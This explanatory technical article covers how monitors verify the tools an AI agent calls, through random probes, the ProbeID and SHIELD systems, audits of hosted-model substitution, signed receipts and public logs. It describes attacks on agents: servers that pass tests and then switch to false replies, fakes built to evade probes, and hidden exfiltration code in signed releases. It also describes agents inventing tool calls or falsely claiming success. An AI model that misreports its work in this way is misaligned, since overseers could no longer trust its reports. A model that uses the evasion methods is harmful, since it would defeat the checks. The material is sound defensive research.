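In the second row, someone has raised the first reading by 5. The readings no longer add up, and a threshold of 1 catches the change. In the last row, the same person has raised the sum by 5 as well. The readings now fit together as well as the true ones did, and the control centre concludes that the first line carries 15. It can't detect the change from these three numbers, because they would be the same if the line really did carry 15.

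The falsifier needs to know the layout of the grid and control the right meters, and Liu and colleagues stress that neither is easy. But in their simulation of a test grid with 1,122 meters, controlling 10 was usually enough to shift one chosen quantity by a chosen amount.

In the substation, an attacker who controls any two of the three meters can change the readings without being detected. If he controls the two line meters, for example, he can raise one by 5 and lower the other by 5, and the sum still fits. If he controls only one meter, any change he makes shows up. To rule out undetected changes, the company has to protect at least two of the meters, and those two would be enough to calculate both flows. The consistency check therefore protects against one bad meter, or several that fail independently, but much less against someone who can coordinate them.

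The same thing happens with the supplier's invoice. The €8,400 total consists of €7,000 for the goods and €1,400 in tax at 20%. If a document reader misreads one of the three figures, they no longer add up and the monitor can stop the payment. But if a fraudster changes the goods to €8,750, the tax to €1,750 and the total to €10,500, the invoice passes every arithmetic check. To catch this, the monitor needs a figure the fraudster couldn't edit, such as the price in the company's own purchase order.

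### The three claims in the invoice

Of the three replies in the invoice example, only the account number can be usefully checked by calculation. Many countries use international bank account numbers (IBANs), which contain two check digits. After a fixed rearrangement, the whole number must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, and swapping two different digits always breaks this rule. The monitor would therefore catch a directory that swapped two digits by mistake, but the fraudster's number would pass because his bank gave him a valid one.

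| Claim | By calculation | By a second source | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account number belongs to the supplier | Typing errors only | Yes, from past payments or a call to the supplier | A false number that every source took from the same place |
| The attachment is "clean" | No | Partly, from a scanner that uses a different detection method | Malware that neither scanner recognises |
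| The payment was "sent" | No | No, since other payment services have no record of it | Any false "sent", until the monitor reads back the bank's records |

The scanner's verdict is the hardest of the three to check. The bank knows whether it moved the money and the supplier knows its own account number, but there may be nobody who already knows whether a new file is harmless. Some vendors also license their detection software from others, so two scanners with different names can miss the same file for the same reason.

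## Can test calls with known answers expose a false tool?

The company can also test the scanner by giving it a file whose status is already known. If the file contains malware and the scanner returns "clean", the report is false. In such a test call, or probe, the monitor compares the tool's reply with a trusted reference reply. The monitor can probe a tool without access to its code or help from its vendor. However, a probe provides direct evidence only about the scanner, and indirect evidence about the supplier's attachment.

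### How many probes it takes

Suppose a tool replies falsely on a fraction $\varphi$ of its inputs, and the monitor picks $m$ probes at random from those inputs. Each probe misses the problem with probability $1-\varphi$. If the picks are independent, all of them miss it with probability $(1-\varphi)^m$, so the chance of catching the tool is

$$1-(1-\varphi)^m$$

For a 95% chance, $m$ has to be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1-\varphi)$.

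| Share of inputs with a false reply | Probes for a 95% chance | Probes for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the formula on two ordinary programs that write data as JSON, one from Python and one from a JavaScript engine. The programs agree on most inputs but differ on a few. For example, one writes 62.0 where the other writes 62. When the programs differed on 30% of the possible test inputs, eight probes told them apart in 95 of 100 trials, close to the 94 that the formula predicts. When they differed on 15%, eight probes told them apart in 65 trials, fewer than the predicted 73, and sixteen probes did so in 93, as predicted.

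### When the formula fails

The fraction $\varphi$ has to be the share of false replies among the probes, which may differ from the share among real calls. For example, if the company tests the scanner whose vendor has it skip large files, but uses only small test files, $\varphi$ is zero for the probes and no number of them would expose the scanner. Picking test files at random from past attachments would be better, because some of those are large.

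A tool can also be false only on the inputs that matter. The fraudster who telephoned the directory's vendor changed one record. If the directory lists 20,000 suppliers, the company would need about 60,000 random probes for a 95% chance of finding that record, or 19,000 if it never asked about the same supplier twice. It would also need to know the right answers already. The formula treats all inputs alike, regardless of how much money is involved, so a company that can make only a few probes should use them on the suppliers it pays most.

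Some tools detect tests and answer them correctly. A scanner might do this for any file from a public malware collection, or whenever 59 calls arrive in one minute at three in the morning. Chen and colleagues tested a fake tool that copied the genuine tool's answers on a chosen share of inputs and changed the rest. When the monitor reused a fixed set of probes that the fake was built to pass, it never told the fake from the genuine tool, however many probes it sent. They then had the monitor draw its probes secretly from a bank of 256. Against a fake that copied 90% of the answers, the monitor identified the genuine tool in 62% of trials with eight probes and 84% with sixteen. The fake's designer had to choose which answers to copy before the monitor drew its probes, so the result does not cover a tool that adapts as probes arrive.

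Payment tools are especially awkward to probe because a realistic probe makes a payment. Chen and colleagues restrict probes to read-only calls or a sandbox, but if the sandbox is the vendor's test mode, the tool can identify every probe. The company could instead send one cent to a second account of its own and check the bank statement, but this would not catch a tool that steals only large payments.

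*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) probes tools without a trusted reference. The agent invents test arguments from a tool's description, and a language model judges whether the reply fits that description. This could catch a reply that contains hostile instructions, but not the fraudster's account number, because any account number fits the description "returns the supplier's account number". The test calls also carry a flag that marks them as mock calls, so a server that can read the flag could behave well only during tests. MCPShield also uses isolation during the real call and reviews past behaviour afterwards. In tests with 76 malicious servers, agents withstood 95.30% of attacks on average with all three defences, compared with 10.05% without them. These figures don't show how much the probes contributed, and they cover servers that the user runs, not remote ones.

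### ProbeID, step by step

Chen and colleagues designed ProbeID for a registry in which several tools carry the same description, because impostors have copied it from the tool that the company approved. For the supplier directory, it would work like this:

1. When the company approves the directory, the monitor generates requests that fit the tool's input schema and stores the replies. This is the reference bank. If the directory is already false at this point, the monitor will accept the same falsehoods later.
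2. Before the agent uses the directory, the monitor secretly draws $m$ requests at random from the bank and sends them to every candidate.
3. It removes fields that change from call to call, such as timestamps and request numbers, puts the remaining fields in a standard order and rounds decimals.
4. It gives each reply a distance from the stored one, between 0 (identical) and 1. If a reply has five fields and only the account number is wrong, the distance is 1/5, or 0.2. It then averages the distances for each candidate.
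5. It picks the candidate with the smallest average. It refuses to pick any if even that one is too far from the reference, or if the runner-up is almost as close.

Often the only candidate is the server the company already uses, and the monitor's task is to detect whether that server has changed since approval. In that case, the monitor only checks whether the average distance is too large.

The third step removes a list of fields, including any named "date" or "id", so a false payment date in such a field would go undetected. In one test, this made 40 altered tools indistinguishable from the genuine ones. But skipping the step would make genuine tools look false. When Chen and colleagues added ten changing fields to every reply and left them in, the genuine tools' average distance from their own references rose to 0.73.

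### 295 probes for nine candidates

How large $m$ must be depends on how different the impostors are. Let $n+k$ be the largest possible number of candidates ($n$ registered tools and $k$ impostors), and let $\delta$ be the chance of a wrong pick that the company will tolerate. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the genuine tool's expected distance from the reference and any false tool's. Chen and colleagues prove that the closest candidate is a correct one with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

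$$m > \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\ln\frac{2(n+k)}{\delta}$$

The proof treats a candidate's average over $m$ probes as an estimate of its expected distance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the estimate is off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. If every estimate is off by less than $\gamma/2$, the genuine tool must come out closest. Setting $\epsilon = \gamma/2$ and adding up this probability over all the candidates gives the bound.

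Suppose there are nine candidate directories, and the false ones get one field in five wrong in every reply, so $\gamma = 0.2$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is $50 \times \ln 360$, or 294.3, so the monitor needs 295 probes. Sending each probe to all nine candidates takes 2,655 calls. Having ninety candidates would raise the number of probes only to 410, but halving the margin $\gamma$ to 0.1 would raise it to 1,178.

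The earlier formula gives much smaller numbers because it treats one mismatch as proof. That works for a tool that always answers the same question in the same way, while the bound also allows for replies that vary. If the monitor counts any difference as a distance of 1, the false directories have a margin of 1, and 12 probes are enough. However, this exact comparison is unreliable when replies contain changing fields that are not on the removal list. In a test with five candidates, it found the genuine tool in 95% of cases when replies were clean, but in only 8% when each reply contained ten such fields. The graded distance still found it in 95% of cases with those fields present.

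The bound also requires that the genuine tool be among the candidates, that the monitor draw its probes at random from inputs on which the margin holds, and that replies not depend on earlier calls. The last condition excludes, for example, tools that keep a running total.

The bound applies to a monitor that always picks a tool. A monitor that may refuse to pick needs a larger margin, $\gamma \geq 4\epsilon$ with $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2(n+k)/\delta)/(2m)}$, to guarantee the same probability of picking the genuine tool. For the nine directories, that means 1,178 probes. With fewer probes it may refuse, but the chance that it picks a false tool stays at or below 5%. That 5% is a share of all checks, including those where the monitor refuses, so if it reached a decision in only one check out of ten, up to half of its decisions could be wrong.

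An attacker can also try to make ProbeID refuse to pick any tool. Chen and colleagues told a code-writing model how ProbeID works and had it write fakes that differed from the genuine tool as little as possible. With eight such fakes among the candidates, ProbeID never picked one, but it refused to pick anything in 90% of cases. It could not have picked a fake in this test, because the genuine tools always gave the same answers and so had a distance of exactly zero. This result would not carry over to a fake that had replaced the genuine tool.

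### A gate in front of a working agent

Chen and colleagues next tested replacement. They took 16 tasks from MCP-Bench, a public benchmark. The tasks use servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculation and scientific computing. In some runs, they swapped the genuine servers for altered ones with the same names and descriptions. Afterwards they sent the agent's calls to the genuine servers and compared the answers to find which replies had been wrong.

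| With altered servers | No gate | ProbeID gate, up to 512 probes per tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies, among calls the researchers could check | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks with at least one wrong reply | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |
| Task success, by the benchmark's measure | 100% | 100% |

The gate refused nothing when the servers were genuine. Three repeats of each test gave the same task counts, but sixteen tasks on four servers are too few to predict how well a gate would do elsewhere. The last row of the table shows that the benchmark recorded complete success even when 15 of the 16 tasks contained wrong values, partly because a language model judges the results and does not flag plausible numbers. A company that checked only whether its agent finished its work would have missed the replacement.

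In the run with genuine servers, the gate made 135,111 test calls to protect 1,417 calls by the agent, or about 95 for each. Exact comparison with at most 32 probes per tool did about as well against the altered servers, with 22 wrong replies and 8 affected tasks, and it used 8,412 test calls instead of the gate's 126,428. Chen and colleagues chose that setting after seeing earlier results and ran it only once, so it may look better than it is.

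### The two tools that no probe exposed

All 20 wrong replies that got past the full gate came from two tools, ten from each. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent stored earlier under a name. The probe generator had no information about the input except that it was a name, so it made names up. No matrix was stored under any of them, so the genuine tool and the altered one both correctly replied that the matrix did not exist. The other tool converts measurements in batches. Its input is a list of nested requests, for which the generator could produce only seven different probes, and none of them used a kind of conversion that the altered server got wrong.

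Both tools had a distance of zero from their references, so more probes of the same kind would not have helped. A person who understood the first tool could have stored a matrix in a sandbox and asked for its determinant. The supplier directory has the same weakness, because a generator that invents supplier names will get "not found" from both an accurate directory and a false one. Someone at the company has to supply real names.

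In a second study, Chen and colleagues fixed their rules and seven kinds of altered reply before drawing any probes, then tested 38 tools. The gate refused every replacement that differed enough from its reference. But a replacement that was false on one input in twenty passed on 14 of the 22 tools that ran locally and had enough different inputs. The gate sent 512 probes, although by the simple formula 59 would usually be enough to hit a false reply. The probes probably did hit some, but the gate allows an average distance of up to 0.06 as possible sampling error, and these replacements stayed below that.

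A stricter threshold, added after the results were known, caught these too. But it also rejected every harmless update that changed a tool's answers, such as one that added a field. For one weather tool, whose replies varied widely between calls, the original threshold was so loose that the gate accepted a replacement that was wrong every time.

### The same questions for eleven weeks

How often would an honest tool set off such a gate? Chen and colleagues recorded replies from 59 tools on 16 published servers, then sent identical requests eleven more times over eleven weeks. The replies of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although their servers' recorded version numbers stayed the same.

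Three of the seven tools report the weather, which had changed. Three others changed after the researchers reinstalled their servers. Each server's version was the same, but the installation probably brought in a different version of a library it depended on, and the wording of error messages changed. The seventh recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. The distance between its replies and the original ones was 0.10 after a day, 0.54 after 22 days and 1.00, meaning they had nothing in common, after 55. The researchers attribute this to the service behind the tool but did not find the cause. None of the changes was evidence of malice.

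The census covered only servers that needed no password and had a reputable publisher or many downloads, so 7 in 59 is not a rate for the whole market. The census does show that a reference bank goes out of date. A monitor that refused every changed tool would have blocked three weather services because their answers changed with the weather. Recording a new reference after every change would eventually lead the monitor to record a false one.

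### Servers that start honest

A monitor with no reference bank can try to learn what is normal from a tool's own early replies. Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested this with servers that returned unaltered replies at first, then began altering them after a fixed or random number of calls. They wrote 360 tasks with the help of a language model, ten for each combination of nine attacks and four kinds of work (finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories). The agent could make up to 15 tool calls per task. An attack counted as successful if the agent adopted the server's false value in its final answer. They excluded sessions in which the agent never received an altered reply.

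Across six models, 69.5% of attacks succeeded, from 60.2% with GPT-5 to 74.1% with GPT-4.1. The researchers take this as direct evidence that the honest phase makes agents less likely to resist, because they expect agents to refuse the same manipulation more easily on a first call. But they report no results for servers that were false from the start, and they leave tests of different switch times to later work, so the agents may believe their tools from the first call.

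Their monitor, SHIELD, compares each reply with those from the honest phase. It first checks for structural oddities, such as an empty result where earlier replies had content, and then for statistical ones, such as a number far outside the earlier range. Finally, a language model can judge whether the reply is plausible for the task. If a check flags a serious enough problem, SHIELD replaces the reply with an error message. This cut the mean success rate to 42.7%, though the rate varied widely between attacks. The table shows seven of the nine attacks, and its last two rows give the range across the six models.

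| Attack | What the server does after the switch | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial authorisation failure | Reports success but leaves out limits on how the agent may use the data | 94.3% | 40.0% |
| Metadata omission | Removes privacy markings from the data | 90.8% | 43.1% |
| Entity spoofing | Returns real data about the wrong company or repository | 90.6% | 74.0% |
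| Semantic reversal | Turns "pass" into "fail", or reverses the order of results | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Gradual drift | Alters values a little more with each call | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Service denial | Returns empty results or lets calls time out | 94–100% | 94–100% |
| Scope escalation | Tries to make the agent reveal secrets such as access keys | 5–11% | 3–11% |

The models mostly ignored attempts to extract secrets, perhaps because their developers train them to resist instructions hidden in tool results. They were much worse at resisting wrong facts. Entity spoofing was also hard for SHIELD to detect, because real data about another company looks like earlier honest replies. A reference bank would work better here if it included the company in question, because the monitor could then check the reply against the right answer to that exact request, not just against a general picture of normal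 replies.

SHIELD made almost no difference to service denial. Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that no monitor of this kind could prevent it. SHIELD can detect that a server has begun to return empty results, but it can't reconstruct data that the server never sent. The agent would need a second server or another trusted source to get that data. The monitor can stop the agent early and identify the server responsible, so that the agent doesn't keep retrying. The argument seems right, and it applies to probes too. If the directory stops returning account numbers, even a perfect test of the directory won't supply them.

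SHIELD also flagged 7.7% of honest calls, so an agent that made 15 calls to an honest server could expect roughly one false flag. Detection also depends on the attacker's timing. If a server gives false replies from the first call, the monitor treats them as normal. A server can also change its replies so slowly that no single change stands out.

Enough test calls could catch a server that changes its answers after a certain number of calls. All the switches in this experiment came within 15 calls, so a company that recorded 512 replies at approval would have triggered them and could have seen the answers change. An attacker could avoid this by making the server switch on a later date instead. Test calls at approval would then find nothing, and the monitor would have to keep making them while the tool was in use.

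### Is a hosted model the one advertised?

The scanner or document reader may rely on an AI model that its vendor rents from someone else. Whoever hosts the model can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper one. The tool's description of itself is then also false, and probes are one of the few ways a customer can check it from outside.

A language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor cannot rely on a single known answer. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) proposes collecting many replies from both the hosted service and a trusted copy of the model, then testing whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. The paper came with a public collection of a million replies for developing such tests.

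Hosts may swap models on only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If $P$ is the distribution of the advertised model's replies, $R$ that of the cheaper model's, and $\epsilon$ the share of requests that the host diverts, the customer receives replies from

$$Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R$$

Here $\epsilon$ has the same role as $\varphi$. With 200 requests and 10% dilution, about 20 replies come from the cheaper model, and the chance that none do is less than one in a billion. The difference is that the auditor still has to recognise these replies, and a single one may look normal.

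Honest hosts make this harder. They choose different settings for how random the wording is, discourage repetition or add their own instructions, usually without documenting it, and every such choice changes the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate these choices from substitution. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each returned reply is to it:

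$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of the word or word fragment at position $t$, which is high if the model gave it a low probability. $H_t$ is the expected surprise at that position, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprise. An honest host's settings tend to shift the scores of all replies together, so the auditor first adjusts the randomness setting in its own calculation until the scores centre on zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and flags the host if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

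The researchers tested this on 26 services they had classed as honest from documentation and a short test, each offering one of two openly available models. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% dilution, the audit caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and request type. Adapted versions of *Model Equality Testing* and of a newer ranking-based test, with thresholds set to tolerate the same honest settings, never caught it in the main short-reply tests. This comparison comes from the audit's own developers, but it fits a warning in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) that audits based only on output or style often hold up poorly against realistic substitution.

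API-TAIL failed badly in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, and the requests were like those of ordinary users. It caught none of the 10% substitutions and only 7% of the 25% ones. This is a cheap and natural swap for a host to make. The method also needs the model's weights, so it can't audit closed models. For those, an auditor can compare a reseller with the developer's official service, as *KBF* (2026) does.

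The best evidence of actual substitution also comes from resellers of closed models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They audited 24 models from three of these resellers, using a method that identifies a model from its characteristic answers to chosen questions. Eleven of the 24 failed the identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82% right through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

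Zhang and colleagues picked the three resellers partly for their popularity, and they don't extend the results to the other 14. A match with another model is evidence that the reseller substituted it, but not proof, and poor answers alone could come from an unstable service. A reseller that passes the audit can also switch models the next day. An audit like API-TAIL's is cheap enough to repeat daily, at less than $0.16 in service charges for 200 requests.

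## What do signatures, receipts and attestation prove?

A tool that passes a test today can behave differently on the next call, but signed evidence can accompany every release and reply. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those bytes.

Suppose the payment vendor signs its reply, "sent". The monitor can prove that the reply came from that vendor, and the vendor can't plausibly deny it later. But the vendor could have signed a false "sent" just as easily. What a signature proves depends on who holds the key, which bytes the signature covers, and what the signer was in a position to know.

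### Signed releases and pinned definitions

A software publisher signs a release so that nobody else can alter it unnoticed. A client can pin the publisher's key, which means storing it and refusing releases signed by any other key. This would have stopped the fake Postmark package if its users had known to expect Postmark's key, because the outside developer didn't have it. If they had pinned the outside developer's key at version 1.0.0, the malicious version 1.0.16 would have passed the check.

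Aun and colleagues tested how much protection signatures and pinning give. They wrote 59 releases of MCP servers, all with valid signatures from the pinned key, and put hidden code in 52 of them. Every release passed the signature check and did the job it advertised. When signatures and pinning were the only defence, confidential data reached an unauthorised destination in 114 of 153 attack runs. The agent itself had forwarded the data in six of those, so the hidden code was responsible for 108, or 71% of all runs. The results show that a signature covers hidden code in the same way as the rest of a release. In one case, the only change was a new version of a library that the tool depended on. The 71% figure doesn't estimate how often signed tools leak data in practice, because the researchers designed the attacks to pass signature checks.

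Checking the signed code for hidden routines was also unreliable. An automated scan flagged only 1 of the 52 releases after the researchers disguised the code, and a short test with decoy data flagged 28. The routines that the test missed included ones that stay inactive at first or wait for a trigger.

A signature is more useful for assigning blame afterwards. Aun and colleagues' defence runs separate copies of a tool, and if the copies send different requests, the defence can save a record of about 7 kilobytes. A third party can then rerun the signed release and confirm the violation in about a third of a second. Because the release is signed, the publisher can't claim that somebody else altered the code. This works only if the tool behaves the same way when someone replays a call and the company can run the code.

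A client can also pin a tool's definition by storing a hash of the name, description, schemas and annotations when the user approves the tool, and asking for approval again if the hash changes. This would catch a hostile instruction later added to the description, or a readOnlyHint that changed from false to true. It would not have caught the hidden copies in the fake Postmark package, which came from a change in the code.

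### Stolen accounts and altered signing tools

A signature can also be valid on something the publisher never meant to sign. In identity-based signing, the publisher logs in through an identity provider and signs with a temporary key tied to that login. npm and Docker Hub both use a system of this kind, Sigstore. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias, 2024) lists three ways to abuse it. An attacker can steal the publisher's login, take over the identity provider, or alter the signing program so that it signs something the publisher didn't intend. The resulting signature passes because it identifies the signer but not the conditions of signing.

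A signing program can't prove it is unaltered by including a hash of its own file with each signature, because an altered program can report the hash of the original. Okafor and colleagues therefore conclude that the hash must come from something outside the program's control. The same argument applies to any tool that identifies itself. The fake Postmark server, for example, still reported its version as 1.0.0 after the malicious update.

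The DiVerify signing system requires evidence about the signing program from a separate, isolated component. It also requires identity claims from several providers and ties them to one random number, so that an attacker can't reuse an old claim. The providers have to be independent, and two accounts linked to the same email address may not be. Signing took less than 400 milliseconds. DiVerify makes it harder for an attacker to sign code in the publisher's name, but it does not examine what the code does.

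### A receipt from the agent's runtime

A receipt is a signed record that a call with given inputs and outputs took place. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system in which the agent's runtime, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, signs a receipt for each one. The model never has access to the signing key. A receipt for the invoice payment would contain the following fields.

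| Field | Content for the payment call | In the signature formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt number | A unique identifier | Yes |
| Tool name | The payment tool | Yes |
| Input hash | A fingerprint of the account number and the amount | Yes |
| Output hash | A fingerprint of the whole reply, including "sent" | Yes |
| Result count | The number of results, here one | No |
| Facts | Values copied from the reply, such as the status and reference | No |
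| Timestamp | The time recorded for the call | Yes |
| Duration | How long the call took | No |
| Signature | A code computed from the covered fields and a secret key | |

The monitor can use the two hashes to confirm a request and reply it has on file, but it can't reconstruct either from the hash alone. The signature is an HMAC, a keyed hash that uses the same secret key to make and check the code. Anyone who can check a receipt can therefore also forge one, so these receipts are useful inside the company but wouldn't convince an outsider who doesn't trust the runtime.

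The last column of the table shows a discrepancy. Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the formula in the paper leaves out the count, the facts and the duration. If the software follows the formula, someone who can edit stored receipts could change a count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature. If the monitor has kept a copy of the full reply, it could still detect the change by counting the results, because the signature covers the reply's hash.

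NabaOS has the model label each claim in its answer with a receipt number and the type of claim, such as a direct report or an inference. A checking program then looks up the receipt and compares the claim with the count and the facts in it. If the model reports a payment and cites a receipt that doesn't exist, it has invented the call. If it reports that a search found nothing but the receipt shows three results, the report is false.

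### Testing the receipts on 1,800 answers

Basu tested this on 1,800 made-up cases in four languages, each with a user's request, simulated tool output and an agent's answer. He inserted a false claim into 1,200 of the answers and left 600 clean. The system detected 91% of the false claims, raised a false alarm on 4% of the clean answers, and took about 12 milliseconds per answer. The best comparison method, a classifier based on features of the answer's text, detected 68% and raised false alarms on 10%.

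The 91% may be too high. There were six kinds of false claim with 200 cases each, so the overall rate should be the average of the six rates. These run from 94.2% for invented tool calls to 78.4% for web sources the agent never opened, and they average 87%. The rates for the four languages do average 91%, so one of the two breakdowns must contain a mistake. The system also missed 5.8% of the invented calls, which is odd because a call that never happened has no receipt and should be easy to catch.

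A signature doesn't help when the tool's reply is false, because the runtime signs a false "sent" like any other reply. Basu states that the system doesn't protect against compromised tools and warns that an attacker who controls one could get false data labelled "Fully Verified". In the test, 98.7% of the claims with that label were correct, and most of the errors came from wrong data in the tool's own output. The tools were simulated, so the 1.3% error rate doesn't show how often real tools are wrong.

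### Protecting the key and matching the receipt to the claim

A runtime receipt is also useless if the agent can reach the signing key. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing into a separate program between the agent and the tool servers, and removes the key from the settings the servers inherit. Its receipts use public-key signatures, so an outsider can check a receipt without being able to forge one. They also record separately whether a call ran and whether it succeeded. In a test with 40 calls, the program correctly distinguished normal replies, errors the tool reported, requests the server rejected before running them, and crashes during a call.

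It records a crash as a call that ran and failed, which stops the agent from claiming success. But a payment tool may have sent the money just before it crashed.

Maxwell's software also compares the agent's written answer with the receipts. In 60 answers from live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims of success, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 supported answers. Maxwell excludes servers that report success but misrepresent their internal state, so the software has the same limit as Basu's system.

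An agent can also cite a genuine receipt for the wrong claim. For example, it might pay one invoice, forget another and cite the first invoice's receipt for both. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) test a check that links the exact words of a claim to the source passage behind it, the version of that source, and the sequence of events that led to the claim. The check caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to replace one of these parts with a part from elsewhere. When they removed one of the links, it caught only 1.6% to 6.3% of the swaps that link was meant to prevent.

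A valid receipt of this kind still doesn't show that the source supports the claim. In another test, Hu and colleagues judged support with a simple comparison of words, which accepted all 16 misleading claims they had written to fool it. They therefore report a receipt's integrity separately from whether the source supports the claim. They also assume that the program recording the events is honest.

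### A receipt from the service that was called

The agent's operator usually controls the runtime, and a dishonest operator could delete or rewrite its receipts. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving the call should sign instead. His protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner. The token carries its issuer's signature, so the agent can't substitute a different key.
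2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the status and the time.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log.
4. The owner later searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes long, whatever the size of the request.

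Figuera assumes that an attacker may control the agent and its operator but doesn't have the services' signing keys. At least one service the agent calls must also be honest. If all the services collude with the operator, they can invent a consistent history, and nobody could tell from the receipts that it was false. If only one colludes, the other services' receipts may contradict its own, but Figuera treats this as useful but not guaranteed.

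The protocol can't reveal actions that produce no receipt. If an agent avoids participating services, its owner sees the same empty log as if the agent had done nothing. Figuera reports that no service has adopted the protocol as of 2026 and that services have no inherent incentive to do so.

Figuera compares seven similar systems and reports that none has the called service sign the receipt. But he also describes one of them, Signet, as letting an MCP server sign its responses with its own key, so some of the idea already exists.

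Sello is designed to let services provide evidence about an agent, but the monitor in the invoice example needs evidence about the service itself. A receipt in which the payment vendor signs "success" is still a self-report, though the company could use it in a dispute. A receipt from the bank would be much better evidence, because the bank knows whether it moved the money and the vendor doesn't have the bank's key. However, the company could find that receipt only if the vendor passed the company's token on to the bank, and a dishonest vendor could leave the token out.

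The fake Postmark package shows what a receipt from the service receiving a request could add. If Postmark had issued a receipt for each request, the input hash would have covered the hidden recipient. A customer who knew exactly what the request should have been could have detected the mismatch by computing the expected hash. The hash wouldn't have shown what was different, and any harmless change in the request would also have caused a mismatch.

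### Proving what a website sent

The bank may never issue receipts, but it probably has a website, and a payment vendor could save a page from it as evidence. An ordinary encrypted connection doesn't prove to outsiders what the bank sent, because both ends share the same session keys. The vendor could have written the page itself and encrypted it with those keys.

A web-session proof, such as one made with TLSNotary, prevents this by splitting the keys on the customer's side of the connection. In the invoice example, the vendor and the monitor would together act as the bank's customer. Neither would have the complete keys until the vendor had committed to the encrypted page it received, and by then it would be too late to forge a different one. The vendor could then reveal the line with the €8,400 payment and keep the rest of the statement private. The bank would see a normal connection and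 wouldn't have to change anything.

This would let the monitor do something close to read-back without its own bank credential. The proof shows that the site with the bank's certificate sent those bytes, but the vendor chooses which page to request and which lines to reveal. The vendor could reveal the payment and hide a later line that reverses it, so the monitor should insist on seeing every transaction since the call. The vendor also has to agree to run the protocol. If it uses an outside notary in place of the monitor, the company has to trust that the vendor and the notary aren't working together.

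### Public logs and conflicting answers

Now suppose the supplier directory gives the company a false account number and gives an auditor the correct one. Both replies have valid signatures, and neither customer would notice unless they compared notes. A public log makes the comparison possible for everyone. Each day the directory's vendor logs the root of its hash tree, the single fingerprint that covers all its records. The company and the auditor accept a record only with a proof that it belongs to that day's root. To satisfy both of them, the vendor would have to log two roots for the same day, and anyone who reads the log could see them. (This assumes that each supplier can appear only once in the tree.)

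The log's operator could help the vendor by showing the company one version of the log and the auditor another. This is detectable because the log is itself a hash tree that the operator may only add to. The operator signs each new root and must be able to prove that each earlier version of the log is the beginning of the later ones. It can't do this for two versions that contradict each other, so its signatures on both roots would be evidence against it.

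The company and the auditor may never compare what they received, so some logs use witnesses. These are independent organisations that check that each new root extends the last one they signed, and then add their own signatures. A client accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. If there are $n$ witnesses and a client requires $q$ signatures, any two accepted roots must have at least

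$$2q - n$$

witnesses in common. An honest witness never signs two contradictory roots. With five witnesses and three required signatures, the overlap is at least one, so a single dishonest witness could be enough to let the operator show two versions. If clients require four signatures, the overlap is three and the operator needs three dishonest witnesses. The disadvantage is that clients can't accept any new roots if two witnesses are offline.

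Someone who steals a service's signing key can put any date on a forged receipt, but can't change when the log recorded it. Figuera therefore uses the log's time to decide which receipts to reject after a theft.

As with the fraud list, a valid proof for each entry doesn't show that no entries are missing, so the operator could return only 10 of an owner's 20 receipts. The owner could download the whole log and search it herself, or have services submit receipts to several logs. Figuera also suggests that a log could sign a statement that its search results are complete, but Sello does not yet provide such a guarantee.

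A log also doesn't expose a false record that everyone receives, such as the one the fraudster planted in the directory. The supplier could still catch him by checking its own record each day, but it has to notice the false record before the company pays. Website owners can similarly check Certificate Transparency logs for certificates they never requested.

### When the verifier accepts forged evidence

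The program that checks evidence can also be wrong. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes a program Hill wrote to check bundles of claimed results, supporting files and the files' hashes. An outside engineer showed that the program would accept a bundle with false headline numbers. Hill adopted the engineer's fix, then found four more ways to get false results accepted. Each worked because the program skipped a comparison it should have made, and none involved breaking the cryptography.

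Hill then measured how well his tests covered the program's refusals. He found 112 places where the program could reject a bundle, disabled them one at a time and reran all the tests each time. In 75 cases, the tests still passed. He had also made a set of 16 tampered bundles to prove that the program could refuse bad evidence, but this set alone detected only 10 of the 112 disabled refusals.

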